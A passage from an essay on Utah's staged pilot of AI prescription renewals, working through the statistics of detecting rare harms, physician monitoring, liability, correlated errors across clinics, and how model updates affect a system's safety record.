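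A system can meet the requirement of no serious adverse events and still cause serious harm in rare cases. If it seriously harmed one patient in 1,000, there would be a 90% chance of seeing no such harm in the first 100 patients and a 61% chance of seeing none in the first 500. The restriction to mild treatments probably does more to prevent serious harm than this requirement does.

In the third stage, physicians have to notice if the system gets worse. Suppose it issues 1,000 prescriptions a month, 10 of them wrong, and physicians read 100 at random. If they investigate whenever they find three or more errors, they will raise a false alarm in about 7% of months. If the number of errors triples to 30, they have a 59% chance of noticing in the first month. By then, about 27 wrong prescriptions that no physician read will have gone to patients.

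A staged plan also needs someone willing to stop it from advancing. In the first five months of Doctronic's pilot, physicians agreed with 91% of the AI's recommendations to renew a prescription, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The sample was small, Doctronic's own physicians did the reviews, and the pilot was still in its first stage. Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program* reports that the state's medical licensing board had already urged officials to suspend the pilot in April 2026. Officials defended the staged design in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), saying that a company must show safety in one phase before starting the next.

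Utah's staged approach also includes liability. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars Nolla from using its terms of service to disclaim responsibility for harm from the AI's outputs. Doctronic has arranged malpractice insurance that explicitly covers its AI, according to IT Brief UK.

### People make unpredictable errors too

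People have always delegated work without being able to predict the other person's mistakes, so unpredictable errors alone do not rule out delegation. A hospital, for example, lets a new doctor see patients even though it cannot predict which ones the doctor will misdiagnose.

The objection is right that unpredictability alone is not a reason to refuse to delegate. The expected-loss rule compares the system's errors with those of whoever would otherwise do the work. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a presentation on Doctronic's pilot, reports that clinicians agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other, and that the disagreements generally involved mild risks. If two physicians agreed on only 91% of renewals, a physician would also fail a test that required 95% agreement.

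Equal agreement does not guarantee equal harm, and a delegator needs broader evidence about an AI system than about a person. Individual human errors are unpredictable, but they follow the familiar patterns that Schneier and Sanders describe, such as falling at the edges of a person's knowledge. A hospital can therefore infer a good deal from a doctor's exam results about work the exam did not cover. Success on one task is weaker evidence about an AI system's performance on another, so the system needs testing on a wider range of the actual work before it gets the same freedom.

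Accountability differs less between doctors and AI systems than it may seem. A careless doctor can lose their licence, and fear of this encourages care. An AI system has no career to lose, but the company that deploys it can lose money or permission to operate. The company's risk is a good substitute for the doctor's only if the company actually pays for the harm and has enough control over the system to reduce that harm.

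Shared errors are a bigger difference. Suppose 1,000 clinics each have a doctor with a 1% chance per year of adopting a wrong rule about doses. If the doctors' mistakes are independent, about 10 clinics will be affected in a typical year. If all the clinics use the same AI, with the same 1% chance of adopting the rule, no clinic will be affected in most years, but about once a century all 1,000 will be.

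Both cases average 10 clinics a year, so the expected-loss rule treats them as equal if total harm rises in proportion to the number of clinics. But it may rise faster, because the patients of 1,000 clinics may overwhelm hospitals that could treat those of 10, and 1,000 claims may bankrupt an insurer that could pay 20. Each clinic could be right to adopt the AI on its own figures while the clinics together take a risk that none of them would choose. However, once someone finds the error, the developer can correct it in every clinic at once, which is much harder with 1,000 doctors.

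Copies of one model also build up a record faster than any doctor can, but an update can make that record obsolete. If Nolla replaced its model after 500 clean cases, the 0.6% limit would apply only to the old model. Doctors change too, as they learn, tire or age, but seldom overnight and never all in the same way.

A developer can reduce this problem by running the new version on the stored cases before releasing it, which nobody could ask of a newly hired doctor. This would catch errors on similar cases, but it would not cover new kinds of patient. It would also be weaker evidence if the developer had used the stored cases to improve the new version.

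The alternative is to restart the stages after each major update, which is safer but slow. Lund reports that Nolla's first stage lasts at least four weeks and its second at least eight. If the company updated its model every two months and restarted each time, the system would never reach the third stage.
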